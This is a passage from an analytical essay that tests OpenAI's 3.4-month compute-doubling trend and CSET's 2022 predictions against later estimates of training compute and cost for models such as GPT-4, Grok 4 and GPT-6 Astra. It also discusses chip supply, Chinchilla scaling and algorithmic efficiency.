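The third was limited budgets, the constraint that Carey had expected to end the trend. The fourth was that companies might not publish their largest models, which would make the measured growth of compute too low without slowing the actual growth. This can't be corrected from published papers, and the problem has grown since 2022 because the leading companies now disclose much less.

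### Where training compute stands in late 2026

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, still gives fivefold yearly growth in training compute for frontier language models since 2020, or one doubling every 5.2 months. A separate Epoch AI summary gives a 90% interval of four- to sixfold, and OpenAI's rate is far above that range.

This is an average over six years, and the current rate may be lower. In a 2025 podcast by Sevilla and Edelman, Yafah Edelman, Epoch AI's head of data, said that growth had probably already dropped below fivefold a year. Part of the growth had come from longer training runs. She did not expect runs to get much longer, because companies want to release products quickly and because a run that starts later can use better chips and algorithms and so go faster. She estimated that without longer runs, compute would grow 2.5- to threefold a year. She also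 said companies could keep up the old pace for at least a couple of years if they used whole clusters for training.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also gives a growth rate of about fivefold, but its chart of training compute uses Epoch AI's data, so it is not an independent check. Recent estimates are also uncertain. For notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024, Epoch AI found growth of 4.4 times a year, with an interval from 1.5 to 11.8, so data from that period alone cannot rule out OpenAI's original rate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that most figures for the largest recent runs are informal estimates.

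A better test is to start from GPT-3's training compute and see which growth rate comes closest to the compute used for GPT-4, which OpenAI released 34 months later. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 operations. Fourfold growth a year would give 1 × 10^25, and fivefold growth would give 3 × 10^25. Doubling every 3.4 months would give 3 × 10^26, about 15 times Epoch AI's estimate.

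Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 operations, the largest total known to Epoch AI, include those used to train Grok 3. According to Sevilla and Edelman, xAI made Grok 4 by training Grok 3 further, which took less compute than Grok 3's original training. Parekh (2026), in *AI: AI Loops 101*, relays a newer, higher estimate from the *New York Times* of nearly 10^27 operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 50 million times as many as for GPT-1 in 2018.

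A fifty-million-fold increase in eight years means that compute doubled in under four months, which would almost match OpenAI's trend. But that count starts from GPT-1, which was a small model for 2018. Starting from AlphaGo Zero instead gives a doubling time of more than eight months. GPT-1 was far below the frontier and AlphaGo Zero was far above it, so neither starting point gives a good measure of how fast the frontier moved.

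In December 2026, Anthropic published a curve showing how well its successive models predict text. Kaplan (2026), who shared it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, remarked that labs rarely release such data. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Anthropic also said that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities, with no more than 10^26 operations, and many with considerably fewer. Vladimir Nesov replied that this does not rule out larger runs for Anthropic's strongest models, and guessed that a run planned for January 2027 would take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations.

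Anthropic's figures suggest that training compute now tracks the capabilities of the best models less closely than Amodei and Hernandez expected, and that it is risky to estimate a model's undisclosed compute from its capabilities.

None of this uncertainty is large enough to rescue the 3.4-month trend. Lyzhov's point on the line, 100 times GPT-3 in April 2021, is about 3 × 10^25 operations. December 2026 is 68 months later, which is 20 doublings, or a factor of about a million:

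3 × 10^25 × 2^20 ≈ 3 × 10^31 operations

The 3.5-month doubling time that OpenAI first published gives 2 × 10^31 FLOP of training compute. The range is roughly 2 to 4 × 10^11 petaflop/s-days, the unit OpenAI used.

| Run or benchmark | Operations |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 |
| Carey's median childhood milestone | 6 × 10^26 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | just under 10^27 |
| Fivefold growth a year from Grok 4 to December 2026 | 5 × 10^27 |
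| 3.4-month trend in December 2026 | 2–3 × 10^31 |

A training run on the trend line would now need at least 40,000 times as much compute as Grok 4. The line reached Grok 4's level in mid-2022, about three years before xAI did. Even an undisclosed run ten times larger than GPT-6 Astra would need more than 2,000 times as much compute to reach the line.

Training compute has come much closer to Carey's childhood milestone. Grok 4 fell just short of it, and GPT-6 Astra exceeded it by about 50%, more than four years after the date Carey's extrapolation implied.

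## Why did CSET expect the trend to break, and was it right?

In July 2019, Jérôme Pesenti, who led AI at Facebook, told a VentureBeat conference that companies like Facebook and Google were reaching the most compute they could afford for one experiment. He cited OpenAI's figure of tenfold yearly growth and said that keeping pace with it was "just not possible". That December he told *Wired* that a top experiment might cost seven figures but would not reach nine or ten, because "nobody can afford that". Martin Ford quotes the *Wired* interview in *Rule of the Robots* (2021).

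In a 2020 talk, *Reasons you might think human-level AI is unlikely to happen soon*, Asya Bergal, a researcher at AI Impacts, allowed for much more spending. She set the ceiling at $200 billion, or 1% of US GDP, as Carey had for the government. If spending started at about $10 million in 2018 and grew 11.5-fold a year, it would reach that ceiling in about four years, so it could sustain the trend alone only until 2022. After that, most of the growth would have to come from cheaper computation. Brockman had told Congress about dozens of start-ups designing AI chips, but Bergal noted that many of the hardware start-ups had not been very successful so far.

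### What the trend line would have cost

In January 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, published a more detailed warning under the same title as OpenAI's post, *AI and Compute*. They calculated what it would cost to stay on the trend line.

Lohn and Musser estimated training costs from the price of renting Google's TPU chips. At its full advertised speed, one TPU would perform one petaflop/s-day in 57 hours, at a cost of about $450. This estimate is deliberately low, since real training runs reach 30–50% of that speed at best. At that rate, training GPT-3 would cost $1.65 million, although Lohn and Musser thought $4.6 million was probably closer.

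Training a model on the trend line at the end of 2021 would have taken just over one million petaflop/s-days of compute. At $450 per petaflop/s-day, that would have cost more than $450 million, and the cost would then have doubled every 3.4 months.

| Date | Cost of a run on the trend line | Comparable expense |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion | National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory |
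| May 2023 | $13.25 billion | finding the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | about $450 billion | a year of the Apollo programme, as a share of GDP |
| June 2026 | about $25 trillion | US GDP |

Lohn and Musser thought it improbable that anyone would spend as much on a model in the near term as the search for the Higgs boson cost, let alone the US GDP. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, if it hadn't already.

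The obvious objection is that computation gets cheaper. Lohn and Musser found little sign of this in recent prices: Amazon had charged the same for its cloud GPUs since at least 2017, and Nvidia's newest data-centre chip gave only 5% more operations per dollar than its 2017 predecessor at the same numerical precision. Training had become faster mainly because chips could work with less precise numbers, and they thought that method was nearing its limits. Still, they tested what would happen if prices halved every four years or every two. If compute doubles every 3.4 months and prices halve every h months, then:

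doubling time of cost = 1 / (1/3.4 − 1/h) months

The cost of a run on the trend line doubles every 3.7 months if prices halve every 48 months, and every 4.0 months if they halve every 24 months. Cost still grows almost as fast as it would at constant prices, so the date when a single run costs more than US GDP moves only from June 2026 to November 2026 in the first case and May 2027 in the second. Both dates are based on prices starting to fall at the beginning of 2021, and they come one or two months sooner if the fall starts at the end of that year. Even if prices halved every year, a run on the trend line would cost more than US GDP before 2030.

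### Not enough chips, and too much traffic between them

The supply of chips could also limit growth in compute, however much developers were willing to spend. Nvidia was selling about 75 million GPUs a year and earned 37% of its revenue from data centres, so Lohn and Musser assumed that 37% of its chips, or 28 million, went there. Because Nvidia had about 80% of the market, they estimated that all makers together sold some 35 million data-centre accelerators a year. They acknowledged that this was probably much too high, because data-centre chips cost more than gaming chips and so make up a smaller share of units than of revenue.

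An accelerator lasts about three years, so about 105 million would be in service at once. Lohn and Musser assumed that each could sustain 163 trillion operations per second, a speed that engineers had measured on one of Nvidia's best chips. If all of them trained a single model for three years, they would perform:

105 million chips × 0.163 petaflops × 1,095 days ≈ 1.9 × 10^10 petaflop/s-days

The trend line reaches this amount in December 2025. Even a tenfold error in the estimate of the chip supply would shift the date by less than a year.

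The last limit was the difficulty of making the chips work together. When engineers split a model's layers, and even individual layers, across many chips, the chips have to keep exchanging results, which can slow the whole training run.

Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG, a 2021 language model with 530 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), used 4,480 GPUs. Each copy of the model was split across 280 of them, in 35 servers of eight. (Lohn and Musser say eight copies ran at once, but those would use only 2,240 GPUs, half the total.) Lohn and Musser thought managing the traffic between GPUs was arguably the main obstacle to larger models, and cited experts who questioned whether engineers could split up transformers much further.

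Engineers have since trained models on many more chips at once. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. Even if xAI had spread that over a full year, it would have needed 28,000 chips running continuously, six times as many as Megatron-Turing NLG used.

### Had the trend already ended?

Lohn and Musser were inconsistent about whether growth had kept to the trend. In their introduction they wrote that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted" from AlexNet to GPT-3. A few pages later they put GPT-3 at about 3,600 petaflop/s-days when the trend line was at 20,000, a shortfall of 2.5 doublings, or about eight months of growth. They also calculated that if anyone had released a trillion-parameter model in October 2021, it would have been a year behind the trend.

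CSET's headline comparison also suggests a slowdown. GPT-3 used 600,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, which is about 19 doublings in under eight years, or one every 4.8 months. Most of those doublings came before 2018. GPT-3 looks close to the trend line on a chart that covers a millionfold range, which may be why CSET called the trend uninterrupted. But CSET's numbers support its more cautious remark that the slowdown may have already begun.

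By CSET's low estimate, a training run that kept up with the trend would have cost $9.4 million when GPT-3 appeared. Carey had thought a company could pay $20 billion. The largest runs therefore fell behind the trend long before they came near any of these limits, including GDP. Lohn and Musser showed that 3.4-month doubling had to end soon, but they did not explain why it ended when it did.

### GPT-4 as a test

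Fourteen months before OpenAI released GPT-4, Lohn and Musser made a more specific guess about it. They defined GPT-4 as a model 100 times larger than GPT-3 and used a formula from OpenAI's research to estimate the least compute that could train it well.

After the release, *Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023) estimated the model's size from the $100 million that OpenAI said it had spent. That amount would rent 24 to 69 million GPU-hours, depending on the discount. Lohn converted those hours into operations, and then into a likely number of parameters.

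| | CSET's guess in 2022 | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 17.5 trillion | 327–550 billion (Lohn) |
| Training compute (petaflop/s-days) | at least 450,000 | 165,000–470,000 (Lohn); about 230,000 (Epoch AI) |
| Cost | about $200 million | $100 million (OpenAI) |

The guess was within about a factor of two for compute and cost, but more than 30 times too high for parameters. (Lohn gives a slightly narrower range of 369–520 billion in his main text. He also mentions a rumour that GPT-4 combined several models of 220 billion parameters each.)

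The error in parameters came from a rule that went out of date within months. In March 2022 Google researchers showed with their Chinchilla model that a smaller model trained on more data performs better for the same compute. Lohn calculated that a trillion-parameter model would cost about $25 million to train under the old rule and about $650 million under Chinchilla's, though the second model would be much more capable. Under Chinchilla's rule, cost rises with roughly the square of the number of parameters, so a model with 17.5 trillion would cost about $200 billion, a thousand times CSET's figure.

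So the close match on compute was partly luck. Lohn and Musser assumed far too many parameters and far too little data per parameter, and the two errors largely cancelled out.

GPT-4 was far below the trend. A training run on CSET's trend line in March 2023 would have cost about $9 billion and used more than 80 times as much compute as GPT-4.

### What the largest runs have cost

Most of the large figures for AI spending in 2026 cover more than a single training run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, and the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the plans for that spending appear in the company's stock-market filing. These sums also pay for serving customers and for hardware that the company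 will use for many runs.

Even a company's research spending is much larger than the cost of its final runs. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024. Only about $500 million of that went on the final runs of all the models it released. The rest paid for things like experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models.

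| Final training run | Estimated cost | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | $4.6 million | estimate that Lohn and Musser preferred |
| GPT-4 (2023) | $100 million | OpenAI |
| Grok 4 (2025) | $490 million | Epoch AI |

The Grok 4 estimate is uncertain because it rests largely on public statements from xAI, which Epoch AI calls vague. No better-documented run since then is clearly more expensive. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's cost estimates up to July 2026, and the highest was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 must therefore be lower than OpenAI's figure of $100 million, since ten times that would be $1 billion. The chart covers only some models, and the companies keep many of their costs secret. If GPT-6 Astra used nearly 10^27 operations, it would have cost just under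 $1 billion at Grok 4's price per operation.

The highest figure in circulation comes from Jeetu Patel, the president of the network equipment company Cisco, who said that training a frontier model now costs $3–5 billion, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn). He may have meant the whole cost of developing a model. If a tenth of that went to the final training run, as at OpenAI in 2024, the run would cost $300–500 million, about as much as Grok 4.

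Pesenti was therefore wrong about what companies could afford. OpenAI spent nine figures on GPT-4 a little over three years after he called that impossible. No documented final training run has cost ten figures, but OpenAI spent several billion dollars on its research programme in 2024, so whether anyone has spent ten figures on an experiment depends on what counts as one. He was right that costs would not keep growing tenfold a year, since that rate would have taken the cost of a run from a few million dollars in 2019 to billions by the end of 2022.

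Costs are still below the higher ceilings. Grok 4 cost about a fortieth of Carey's $20 billion limit for a company, and less than a twentieth of Lohn and Musser's figure for the cost of the Higgs search. Even Patel's upper figure is a quarter of Carey's limit.

The price of computation fell faster than Lohn and Musser assumed. Grok 4 cost about $85 per petaflop/s-day, compared with their $450, which means the price halved about every 18 months. The real fall was larger, because the $450 figure assumed that chips would run at full speed. Their conclusion still holds, because even at Grok 4's price, a run on the trend line in mid-2025 would have cost about $500 billion, a thousand times as much as Grok 4.

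With slower growth, the GDP argument gives a much later date. Cottier and Rahman (2024) measured how fast the cost of the largest runs was rising in *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*. Grok 4's training cost would have to double nearly 16 times to equal US GDP, so at that rate the largest run would cost that much in about 2036. Lennart Heim, who worked on the analysis with Sevilla, had already put the date in the mid-2030s (Fortune, 2024). He added that a model would have to be "quite good" to justify spending even 1% of GDP on it.

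Costs may already be rising more slowly than that. In 2024 Epoch AI forecast that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued, and no run had clearly cost that much by mid-2026.

### Did progress come to depend less on compute?

Lohn and Musser also made a riskier claim. They expected AI researchers to turn away from adding ever more compute and rely instead on better algorithms and more specialised applications. Their example was AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which trained for a few weeks on 16 TPUs, probably at a cost of only tens of thousands of dollars.

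CSET did not think that better algorithms could fully replace the lost growth in compute. It cited Hernandez and Tom Brown, who had measured a 25-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency from 2012 to 2018. That is about 1.7-fold a year, while compute for the largest runs was growing 11.5-fold a year.

These gains had also been happening all along, so continuing at the same pace would not make up for slower growth in compute. Efficiency gains and compute growth together had been raising effective compute about 20-fold a year. With compute growing only fivefold a year, efficiency would have to improve fourfold a year to keep up. This estimate is rough because Hernandez and Brown's figure covers one old task. Lohn and Musser themselves noted that efficiency in some areas had briefly improved almost as fast as compute had grown.

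In *Scaling AI*, Lohn added an argument about diminishing returns. OpenAI had published a curve showing how often models of different sizes solved a set of programming problems. Lohn converted the compute into dollars, assuming that GPT-4 had cost $100 million:

| Training cost | Share of attempts that succeed |
|---|---|
| $10 million | about 64% |
| $100 million | about 74% |
| $1 billion | about 80% |
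| $1 trillion | about 91% |

Researchers had already reached 94.4% on the full test by finding better ways to use GPT-4, which Lohn took as a sign that ingenuity could achieve more than spending. He also pointed out that larger models cost more to operate, which gives companies a reason to prefer smaller ones. Under Chinchilla's rule, a model that costs 100 times more to train costs ten times as much to operate. He thought companies already seemed more reluctant to spend on larger training runs.

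A weakness of the programming example is that a test capped at 100% will always show diminishing returns near the top, and the last few percent may be worth far more than the first. Lohn allowed for this when he wrote that small improvements might unlock valuable or dangerous abilities.

Companies kept increasing their use of compute. The compute used in the largest known training run grew about 1,600-fold in the five years between GPT-3 and Grok 4, which was slower than OpenAI's trend but still rapid. Anthropic's total compute spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to almost $40 billion a year by late 2026. Lohn and Musser were right that growth would slow rather than stop, but they underestimated how much growth would remain.

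CSET was partly right about efficiency. Anthropic said in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train (relayed in Willison 2025). That is less than OpenAI had spent two years earlier on GPT-4, a less capable model. But Anthropic also said that its future models would be much bigger. The cost of a final training run can also leave out a lot of compute. About nine-tenths of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to work other than final runs, including the search for better methods. At the leading companies, better algorithms have come from using more compute as well as from ingenuity.

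### Talent, compute and access

Lohn and Musser expected progress to depend on better algorithms, so they advised governments to compete for researchers rather than try to outspend rivals on computers. They recommended more AI education in the United States and more visas for foreign specialists. They also advised the planners of the National AI Research Resource, a proposed US programme to support researchers, to teach people how to manage large training runs as well as giving them compute.

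Training more people still looks partly sensible, because getting tens of thousands of chips to work together took skilled engineers. But researchers who want to work on the largest models now need more compute than they did in 2022, so training researchers is a poor substitute for giving them access to compute.

Lohn and Musser also wanted the owners of large models to let vetted outsiders study those models, with precautions against misuse, because they feared that a few rich organisations would otherwise dominate the field. This recommendation did not depend on compute becoming less important, and it is more pressing if compute stays important. When they wrote, repeating GPT-3's training run would have cost about $5 million, which a well-funded university project might have raised, but training Grok 4 cost about 100 times as much.
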